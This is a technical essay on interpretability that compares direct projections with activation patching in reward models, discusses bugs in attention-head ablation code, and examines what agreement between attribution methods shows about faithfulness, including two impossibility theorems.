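Self-repair and erasure are reasons to expect projections and interventions to disagree somewhat. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) measures this disagreement in two reward models, which score responses so that developers can train language models to produce ones people prefer. A reward model's output head returns a single number instead of a logit for each word, so a direct projection is the dot product of a component's output with the reward weights.

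Nadaf used pairs of responses to the same prompt, one preferred and one not. Both models, Skywork and ArmoRM, have 32 layers and therefore 64 attention blocks and MLPs. For each of these components, the library computes a projection at the final token, where the model reads off the reward. For the intervention, Nadaf ran the preferred response, replaced the component's output at every token with its output on the other response, and recorded the change in the reward. The table gives the rank correlation between the absolute sizes of the 64 projections and those of the 64 patching effects:

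| Model | Helpfulness | Correctness | Safety | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | −0.445 | −0.255 | −0.067 | −0.256 |
| ArmoRM | −0.282 | +0.125 | +0.075 | −0.027 |

Four of the six correlations are negative, including all three with *p* below 0.05. On the Skywork helpfulness pair, the last three MLPs had the largest projections, at 5.60, 1.90 and 0.91, but patching late MLPs had almost no effect. The largest patching effects were 30.31 for the first MLP, 11.53 for the second and 6.09 for the first attention block. Nadaf concludes that projections are useful for exploration but can't replace patching for causal claims.

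That advice is sensible, but the size of the disagreement may reflect how this comparison was done more than it reflects a problem with projections. Each correlation comes from a single pair of responses, the first in its category, as Nadaf acknowledges. Patching all 64 components took about half an hour per pair, compared with about ten seconds for the projections. Nadaf also computes the *p*-values as if the components were 64 independent observations, although they all belong to the same run of the same model. The choice of statistic matters too. On the ArmoRM correctness pair, the Pearson correlation was 0.42, while the rank correlation was only 0.125.

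Using absolute values is a smaller problem. It hides differences in sign, but it can't explain the low correlations, because if the signed values had matched closely, their absolute values would have matched too.

A more serious difference is that the projections cover only what a component writes at the final token, while the patches replace its output throughout the sequence. Replacing the first MLP's output everywhere gives the later layers embeddings from one response and MLP outputs from the other. The resulting effect of 30.31 is almost five times the average reward difference between the two responses in that category (6.4). Much of that effect could come from the mismatch disrupting the later layers, which no projection at the final token would show.

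The last MLP has a projection of 5.60 but a patching effect near zero. No attention block or MLP comes after it, so none can respond to the change, and its total effect must equal its direct effect apart from the final normalisation. Nadaf suggests that patching late MLPs does little because parallel paths compensate, but the result for the last MLP needs another explanation.

One possibility is that the 5.60 describes the MLP's contribution to a single response. If the MLP contributed about as much to the other response, swapping the two outputs would change little, and the projection of their difference would also be small. Another is that the final normalisation offset the change. A third is that the patch was misaligned, because the two responses may differ in length. If the code patched only the positions that both responses have and the dispreferred one was shorter, the final token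 would keep its original MLP output. Patching the last MLP would then have no effect on the reward, while patching early layers would still have a large effect through attention, which is the pattern Nadaf reports.

These explanations are easy to test by replacing the last MLP's output at the final token while holding the normalisation scale fixed. The patching effect must then equal the projection of the difference between the original and replacement outputs. If it doesn't, the comparison for the other 63 components isn't informative yet.

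A study of sparse autoencoders offers an analogy for how much the position can matter. In *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure*, Noël (2026) ablated single features and measured the change in the next-token distribution. Researchers usually measure each feature at the token where it is most active, but six versions of an autoencoder trained with different settings rarely agreed on that token. On Gemma-2-2B, 7.6% of the variance in measured effects looked like disagreement between the autoencoders about particular features. This fell to an estimated 0.0% when Noël measured all six at the same tokens. The study ablated features, not heads or MLPs, so its figures don't carry over to reward models.

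### A close match in everyday reasoning

Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, reached the opposite conclusion about attention heads. They gave people and language models short puzzles about everyday events. One puzzle asks whether soup on the table gets warmer or colder when someone turns on the stove. They wanted to know which heads respond to a change that should alter the answer, such as "North" to "South", and which respond to a change that shouldn't, such as "painting" to "mountain".

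They used direct projections onto the logit difference between the two answers to estimate the effects of patching, because patching every head for every puzzle in many models would have taken a lot of compute. To justify this, they ablated individual heads and compared the results with the effects the projections predicted. They plot the Pearson correlations and describe the alignment as very strong.

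Several differences from Nadaf's study could explain the contrast:

| | Reward models | Everyday reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Components | Attention blocks and MLPs | Single attention heads |
| Intervention | Output from another response | Ablation of the head |
| Output | Reward for a response | Logit difference between two short answers |
| Statistic | Rank correlation of absolute sizes | Pearson correlation |

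The type of component is probably one of the main reasons. A single head adds a small part of what its attention block writes, so removing it disturbs later layers less than replacing a whole block or MLP. The reward-model result also depends heavily on the first and last MLPs, which a study of heads leaves out. Component type can't be the full explanation, though, because the largest patching effects on the Skywork correctness pair came from attention blocks in the middle layers.

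The choice of statistic may explain some of the remaining difference, because a few late heads with large direct effects could produce a high Pearson correlation almost by themselves. Without both statistics for both studies, it's hard to know how much the results really differ.

Despite the good overall match, the projections may also be inaccurate for the heads that matter most to Studdiford and Lupyan's argument. They found that the heads sensitive to irrelevant content tend to be in earlier layers than the heads sensitive to the relation itself. More layers come after an early head and can use, erase or replace its output, so its direct and total effects are more likely to differ. A separate correlation for each layer would show whether the projections work in the early layers.

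In their later ablations, removing the heads that the projections had marked as content-sensitive reduced the match between the model's answers and people's more than removing random heads did. The projections had therefore identified a group of heads that affected the model's answers, but the ablations didn't test the estimate for each head.

### Ablations that remove the wrong thing

A low correlation can also come from a mistake in the intervention. GPT-2's attention block concatenates its heads' outputs into one vector and multiplies it by an output matrix, which mixes the heads together. To ablate one head, the code must zero that head's part of the vector before the multiplication. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found existing code that zeroed a slice of the same size after the multiplication.

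Removing an attention head can have a different effect from zeroing an entry of the block's output. Suppose a block has two heads that produce 2 and 3, and its output matrix returns their sum and difference, (5, −1). Without the first head, the block should return (3, −3). Zeroing the first entry of the block's output instead gives (0, −1), which keeps the first head's contribution to the second entry and loses the second head's contribution to the first.

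Huang compared the two versions on all 144 heads of GPT-2 Small, using a task in which the model sees four words, then the first three again, and has to produce the fourth. The heads' measured effects correlated at only 0.057 between the versions, and the two lists of the five most important heads did not overlap. On DistilGPT2, a smaller related model, the correlation was 0.001. One of the versions is wrong because it doesn't ablate a head at all, but its code runs without an error and returns plausible numbers. A researcher who used it to check direct projections would probably find no relation and might blame the projections.

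Even when the code is correct, accuracy can fail to show an ablation's effect. GPT-2 Small got 0% of a set of addition problems right, so no ablation could lower its accuracy. On the copying task it was right 99.5% of the time, and an ablation could make it much less confident without changing its answers. The log probability of the right answer shows changes in both cases.

Huang also tested whether the most important heads mattered specifically for copying. Ablating the top five, selected on half the examples, lowered the log probability by an average of 0.41 on the other half, compared with 0.03 for random heads. However, it also made the model worse at the addition problems. The damage to copying beyond the damage to addition wasn't clearly larger than for random heads (*p* = 0.078), and the evidence was weaker in a larger run (*p* = 0.274).

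Four of those five heads are in the first two layers. The largest patching effects on the Skywork helpfulness pair were also in the first two layers, which fits the idea that almost everything a model does depends on its early components. Changing an early component may have a large total effect partly because it damages the model in general, so a direct projection that gives the component a low score for one answer isn't necessarily missing anything specific to that answer.

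The choice of replacement also matters, because a component could look important under one replacement and unimportant under another. Setting a head's output to zero puts the model in a state it never encountered in training, and using averages or outputs from other inputs only partly avoids this. Van Breda and Acar (2026), in *Explaining the Explainer*, studied a transformer that reads numerical data and writes a formula to fit them. For formulas containing a sine, the model always had "sin" among its top three predictions. Replacing the outputs of all the components under study with their averages reduced this to 0%. The figure was 24% with outputs averaged over formulas that used other operators, and 70% with outputs from the same formula with a cosine instead.

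In the same paper, van Breda and Acar report that what they call direct logit attribution failed to identify the components that the model relied on. Their procedure is not a direct projection, so this result is not further evidence against projections. They patched out one component at a time, measured the change in the logit, and ranked the components by the size of that change. They then restored the components to a fully patched model in that order. Restoring the first 50 brought no improvement, and the model needed almost all the components to work properly again.

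This finding about total effects shows that the effects of patching components one at a time may not predict how the components work together. It did not involve direct projections, which would have been hard to apply because the components were in the encoder, whose output reaches the prediction only through a separate decoder.

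## What would agreement establish about faithfulness?

Two methods that make mistakes for different reasons are unlikely to make the same mistake, so when both pick the same token as the most important, they are more likely to be right than either method is alone. This is the best argument for checking token relevance against a direct projection, but it depends on how independent the methods' errors are.

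### Independent and shared errors

Suppose that one of a text's ten tokens matters most to the prediction, and that each method finds it with probability 0.7. If the errors are independent and fall evenly on the other nine tokens, both methods are right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. They pick the same wrong token with probability 0.3 × 0.3 × 1/9 = 0.01. So they agree half the time, and the probability that an agreed token is right is

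*0.49 / (0.49 + 0.01) = 0.98*

If the methods always make the same errors, they always agree, and the probability stays at 0.7. Other cases fall in between:

| Errors of the two methods | How often they agree | Probability that an agreed token is right |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, spread over nine tokens | 50% | 0.98 |
| Independent, but always on the same tempting token | 58% | 0.84 |
| Identical in half of all texts, independent in the rest | 75% | 0.79 |
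| Identical in every text | 100% | 0.70 |

In this table, the more often the methods agree, the weaker the evidence that a token they agree on is right. The table assumes that each method is right with probability 0.7, but in practice nobody knows this figure. Two methods that agree on 75% of texts could share half their errors, as in the third row. They could also be independent and each right about 86.5% of the time, in which case a token they agree on would be right more than 99% of the time. The rate of agreement doesn't show which case applies.

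Agreement adds evidence only if the second method is also accurate. One that picks tokens at random will agree with the first method in 10% of texts, and the agreed token will be right with probability 0.7, the same as for the first method alone.

The calculation assumes that there is one right answer. *Order in the Court* points out that a ranking of tokens may capture only a small part of a model's behaviour, so many rankings could be equally faithful. In "The movie is mediocre, maybe even bad," one good method could rank "mediocre" highest and another "bad".

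Published correlations suggest that much agreement comes from similar formulas. *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2022) compared explanations of DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on five datasets. The rank correlation (Kendall's tau) was 0.39 to 0.55 between integrated gradients and Grad-SHAP, which builds on integrated gradients, and 0.45 to 0.60 between DeepLIFT and Deep-SHAP, which builds on DeepLIFT. Between integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, it was only 0.05 to 0.22.

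If the related methods agreed mainly because they had identified the right tokens, an accurate unrelated method should have agreed with them too. But agreement also depends on the model. In *Order in the Court*, the average correlation between unrelated methods was 0.11 on DistilBERT and 0.43 on an LSTM, an older type of network that reads text one token at a time.

Measuring shared errors directly requires a model for which the correct attribution is known. *AttributionLab* (2023) uses synthetic image models with this property, and attribution methods lacked consensus even on these. It scores each method separately against the truth, but the same set-up could be used to measure how often two methods choose the same wrong feature. The argument from independent errors depends on that rate.

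### What the two families share

Source-token contributions and CP-LRP both hold the attention weights fixed. In the earlier example, where a head's values at "superb" and "drags" projected to 4 and −4, both methods give the two words +3 and −1. If removing the word "but" would make the head attend equally to both words, its contribution would fall from 2 to 0. The whole contribution would then depend on "but", and neither method would show this even though their scores agree exactly.

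The table shows where the main methods could err together:

| Method | Attention weights | Normalisation scale | MLPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source-token contribution | Fixed | Fixed | Left out |
| DePass | Fixed | Fixed | Divided by a softmax |
| CP-LRP | Fixed | Fixed | Divided in proportion to signed contributions |
| AttnLRP | Allowed to vary | Fixed | Divided in proportion to signed contributions |
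| Integrated gradients | Allowed to vary | Allowed to vary | Averaged along the path |

Of these methods, integrated gradients shares the fewest assumptions with direct projections. However, it did no better than chance in some of the deletion tests, and agreement with a method that performs near chance adds little evidence of faithfulness. AttnLRP is often more accurate, but like direct projections, it uses a fixed scale. CP-LRP shares the most assumptions with direct projections, which may be why it and ALTI-Logit both succeeded on GPT-2 and both failed on Llama.

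Masking tokens and rerunning the model has even less in common with a relevance score, because it holds nothing inside the network fixed. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* traces the failures of gradient methods to a mismatch between local sensitivity and the larger changes people care about, and the failures of perturbation methods to inputs unlike the training data. Because these causes of error differ, agreement between a relevance score and a masking test is better evidence of faithfulness than agreement between two methods that freeze attention.

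The methods in all these pairs share some assumptions. Both normally explain the same logit through the same output weights, so a shift that raises every logit can distort both results. Both also give each token a single number, which can't represent an interaction between words. Two methods can also agree only because they share a lexical bias. Kamp and colleagues found that attribution methods have such biases, systematically favouring particular words or punctuation marks.

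Developers can train a model to make its explanations agree. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* does this by adding agreement to the training objective. Agreement in such a model could be genuine, for instance if training has made the model closer to linear. But because the developer has selected for agreement, it can't serve as an independent check of faithfulness.

### What agreement can support

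Agreement supports a claim only if the methods would probably have disagreed had the claim been false. Agreement is therefore good evidence of correct code only when algebra requires the scores to match, as at the final layer, because a sign error in one method would break the match.

Agreement between the two methods would not reveal an error common to both calculations. For example, if the code reads a padding token instead of the last real token, both methods will use the wrong hidden state and still agree perfectly. To catch this, a user can check that the scores and biases add up to the logit that the model returns in an ordinary run.

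The next claim is that the ranking is stable under the methods' shared assumptions. Agreement shows that the ranking holds despite the methods' differences. For example, CP-LRP and DePass divide an MLP's output differently, but both freeze attention. If they rank the words alike, the ranking probably doesn't depend much on how the MLP outputs are divided. It could still change once attention is free to vary, so a further test is to add a method such as AttnLRP and to try several baselines with integrated gradients. None of this shows that the ranking would stay the same if the model were retrained.

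Predicting what deletion will do is a stronger claim, and the prediction has to specify the intervention. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that common tests of faithfulness can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. *Comprehensiveness* deletes the chosen words and measures how far the score falls, while *sufficiency* keeps only those words and measures how much of the score remains.

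Suppose a model adds 4 to the logit for "negative" if a review contains "mediocre", "bad" or both, and adds 1 more if it contains "slow". A review with all three words has a logit of 5. Deleting "slow" lowers it to 4, while deleting "mediocre" changes nothing, so "slow" does better on comprehensiveness. Keeping only "mediocre" gives a logit of 4, while keeping only "slow" gives 1, so "mediocre" does better on sufficiency. Two methods that agree on "mediocre" would therefore pass the sufficiency test but fail the comprehensiveness test.

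Results can also depend on what replaces the original tokens. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) ranked attribution methods by how much of a text had to change before the model's label flipped. It compared seven kinds of replacement, including erasing tokens, masking them and using editors that write counterfactual text. For a fine-tuned model, all seven ranked the methods similarly. For an instruction-tuned one, only the editors' rankings correlated highly, probably because the other replacements produced unnatural inputs. A claim about deletion should therefore hold for more than one kind of replacement, including a natural one, and the words chosen for deletion should have more effect than randomly chosen words.

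A claim about mechanism goes further, because it concerns the route by which a word affects the output. In one model, a head might copy information from "superb" straight to [CLS]. In another, an early head might move it to "acting", and a later head might copy it from there to [CLS]. "Superb" could have the same relevance in both models, and a traced-back projection such as DePass could confirm the score in both. That agreement wouldn't reveal the route. Source-token contributions would give a clue, because they would be higher for the position of "superb" in the first model and for that of "acting" in the second.

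Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, argue that such claims require intervening on the components. In a good test, researchers would name the heads in advance, ablate them separately and together in case they are redundant, and compare the measured effects with the predicted ones on new sentences. They would also check that the damage from ablation is specific to the task.

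### The disagreement problem

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who use explanation methods at work. Twenty-two almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often found the methods disagreed. They cared about which features ranked highest, in what order and with what sign. All but one thought the raw scores of different methods weren't directly comparable.

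Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods on tables, images and text. The text model was an LSTM that sorted news articles by topic. For most pairs of methods, fewer than 10% of the top 11 words had the same rank in both lists, which the researchers call severe disagreement. This measure is very strict, though. Two lists could contain the same 11 words and have none at the same rank, if the last word in one list came first in the other and the rest stayed in order. On the same articles, LIME, which fits a simple model around one input, had rank correlations of between 0.4 and 0.6 with the other methods. The gradient methods agreed more with each other than with the methods that perturb the input, which again points to shared assumptions.

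In another study, Krishna and colleagues showed people pairs of conflicting explanations. In 86% of responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or didn't know how to resolve the conflict.

Yet disagreement also carries information. In the example with ten tokens and independent errors, the methods disagree half the time. When they do, each has a probability of 0.42 of being right, and the probability that neither is right is 0.16. Testing just two tokens would therefore find the right one 84% of the time. Disagreement also shows where an intervention is most worth the cost, and its form can suggest which one to try:

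| Pattern | What it may indicate | Test to separate the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| High relevance, small source-token contribution | Later MLPs transform the token's information, or the information arrives through another position | Change the token, first with the MLPs held at their original outputs and then with the other positions' hidden states held fixed. The effect should shrink when this blocks its route |
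| Small relevance, large source-token contribution | The position contains other words' information, or later layers erase the contribution | Change the neighbouring words and see whether the contribution changes. Then remove the contribution and see whether the logit falls |
| Small relevance, large position logit | The model doesn't use the hidden state at that position, or relevance misses a real route | Replace that hidden state before the last attention layer. If the logit changes, the model uses it |
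| Opposite signs | The methods explain different outputs, or the position combines words with opposite effects | Explain the same logit difference with both methods, then trace the position's contribution back to the input |
| Methods that freeze attention agree, but AttnLRP differs | The token steers attention, or AttnLRP estimates that effect badly | Replace the token with attention free to change, then with the original weights. A gap between the effects shows steering |
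| Both scores high, small deletion effect | Another word supplies the same evidence, or both methods share an error | Delete the token together with its likely duplicates |
| Both scores low, large deletion effect | The token steers attention, or deletion makes the text abnormal | Use a natural replacement, then repeat with the original attention weights |

The earlier two-coordinate example shows the first pattern. Relevance propagation would give the early layer a score of 4, although its direct projection is 0. Removing that layer's output lowers the logit by 4 if the MLP's output can change, and by 0 if that output is held fixed. Both scores are correct, since each matches one of these results, and the difference between them is the early layer's effect through the MLP.

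These tests can have faults of their own, as the mismatch between patches and projections in the reward-model study showed.

### Two impossibility theorems

The two most relevant impossibility theorems prove something narrower than the claim that no token score can be trusted, even when another method agrees with it.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, ask whether a feature's score shows how the output would change if the feature changed near its actual value. Suppose two models each have a single input *x*, with an actual value of 2 and a baseline of 0. The first model's output rises steadily from 0 at the baseline to 1 at *x* = 2. The second's rises from 0 to 2 at *x* = 1, then falls to 1 at *x* = 2 and keeps falling. Completeness requires a score of 1 in both cases, so the score alone doesn't show whether a slight increase in *x*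 would raise the output, as in the first model, or lower it, as in the second.

The theorem covers methods that are complete and *linear*. Linearity here means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients and SHAP satisfy both conditions. The theorem also assumes that:

- the feature can vary continuously around its actual value, and the baseline includes values outside the range that the user is asking about;
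- the class of possible models is rich enough to combine the local behaviour in question with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere, as ordinary ReLU networks can.

Suppose a user relies on the score alone to decide between two local behaviours, such as rising and falling. Then

*specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity*

where specificity and sensitivity are the worst-case probabilities of deciding correctly when the first or the second behaviour is the true one. Tossing a coin gives ½ for each, so the score guarantees nothing better than guessing.

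For any score and any local behaviour, the proof constructs a model that has that behaviour and in which *every* complete and linear method gives a feature that score. Integrated gradients and SHAP would agree exactly on this feature, but we could infer nothing from their agreement about how the model behaves near the input.

This is a worst case over all the models in the class, and the methods might work better on trained networks. But in experiments on tables and images, both methods were close to guessing when asked whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that feature. Simpler local methods such as plain gradients sometimes did better on the tables, but no method did much better than guessing on the images.

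The theorem doesn't rule out reliable scores for linear models, using gradients to predict the effects of very small changes, or running the model repeatedly on changed inputs, as Bilodeau and colleagues recommend. It also doesn't cover questions whose range of values includes the baseline. Relevance propagation and direct projections generally fall outside the theorem because their scores sum to the output rather than to its change from a baseline, but this doesn't show that they answer the question any better.

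Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, consider what happens when a model is trained again. They argue that if features are *collinear*, meaning strongly correlated, no ranking of them can have three properties at once:

- *faithful*: it puts one feature above another whenever the model gives the first more importance;
- *stable*: it is the same for every trained model;
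- *complete*: it decides every pair of features, which is unrelated to the completeness of integrated gradients.

The proof assumes that for any two features in a correlated group, one trained model gives more importance to the first and another gives more to the second. A complete and stable ranking must place one feature above the other, so it must be wrong about one of the models. The conclusion follows almost immediately from the assumption, so the main question is how often trained models differ in this way. Caraker and colleagues report unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets.

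The result doesn't apply if the features are uncorrelated, if training always produces the same model, or if the training algorithm is built to favor some features over others. It also doesn't rule out a faithful and complete ranking for one fixed model, which is what most users of token relevance want. It concerns how features, such as income in a credit model, rank in importance across a whole dataset, so it applies to the words of a single review only by analogy.

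Two methods can agree about one model without telling us anything about another. Relevance propagation and a direct projection might both rank "mediocre" highest in one classifier and "bad" highest in a retrained copy, and be right each time. In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, Thackshanaramana (2026) found across 24 datasets that models with identical predictions could have substantially different attributions, especially if the models were of different types, such as a decision tree and a linear model.

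As one remedy, Caraker and colleagues propose averaging the scores over many retrained models and accepting ties between correlated features. The averages are a stable measure of what such models tend to learn, but they no longer explain the particular model in use. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) instead scores groups of features. It proves that scores for single features fail even on very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and that scores for groups can succeed. In the review, "mediocre" and "bad" would get a joint score of 4 rather than separate scores.

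Reports of the first theorem often overstate its scope. Sarpong and Commey cite it as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements. Caraker and colleagues write that completeness and linearity can't coexist, which is false, since integrated gradients and SHAP have both.

### Methods that answer different questions

A simpler reply to the disagreement problem is that methods need not agree if they measure different things. Suppose "New" and "York" always occur together, and a classifier adds 4 to a logit when it sees "York" but ignores "New". One version of the Shapley value replaces an absent word with a baseline, and gives "York" 4 and "New" 0. Another version infers the absent word from those still present. "New" alone then implies "York", so each word gets 2. Both versions are correct, because the first describes which word the model uses and the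 second describes which words carry information about its output.

Relevance and source-token contributions differ in a similar way, since only relevance is meant to include indirect routes to the output. *Order in the Court* accepts this kind of reply and concludes that low agreement means only that users can't assume the methods are interchangeable, not that the methods are wrong.

I think the reply is right, but it limits what agreement can show. Shanklin and colleagues distinguish disagreement about what to measure from disagreement between two measurements of the same thing. Validating a measurement by checking that it converges with another makes sense only in the second case. So a researcher who excuses a low correlation because the two scores measure different things can't treat a high correlation on the next model as confirmation that both are accurate.

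If relevance and source-token contributions match closely, and shared assumptions don't explain the match, most of each token's influence probably reaches the read position directly, with little of it passing through later MLPs or other positions. Researchers can test this by changing a token while holding those MLPs and positions fixed. Most of the token's effect should remain.
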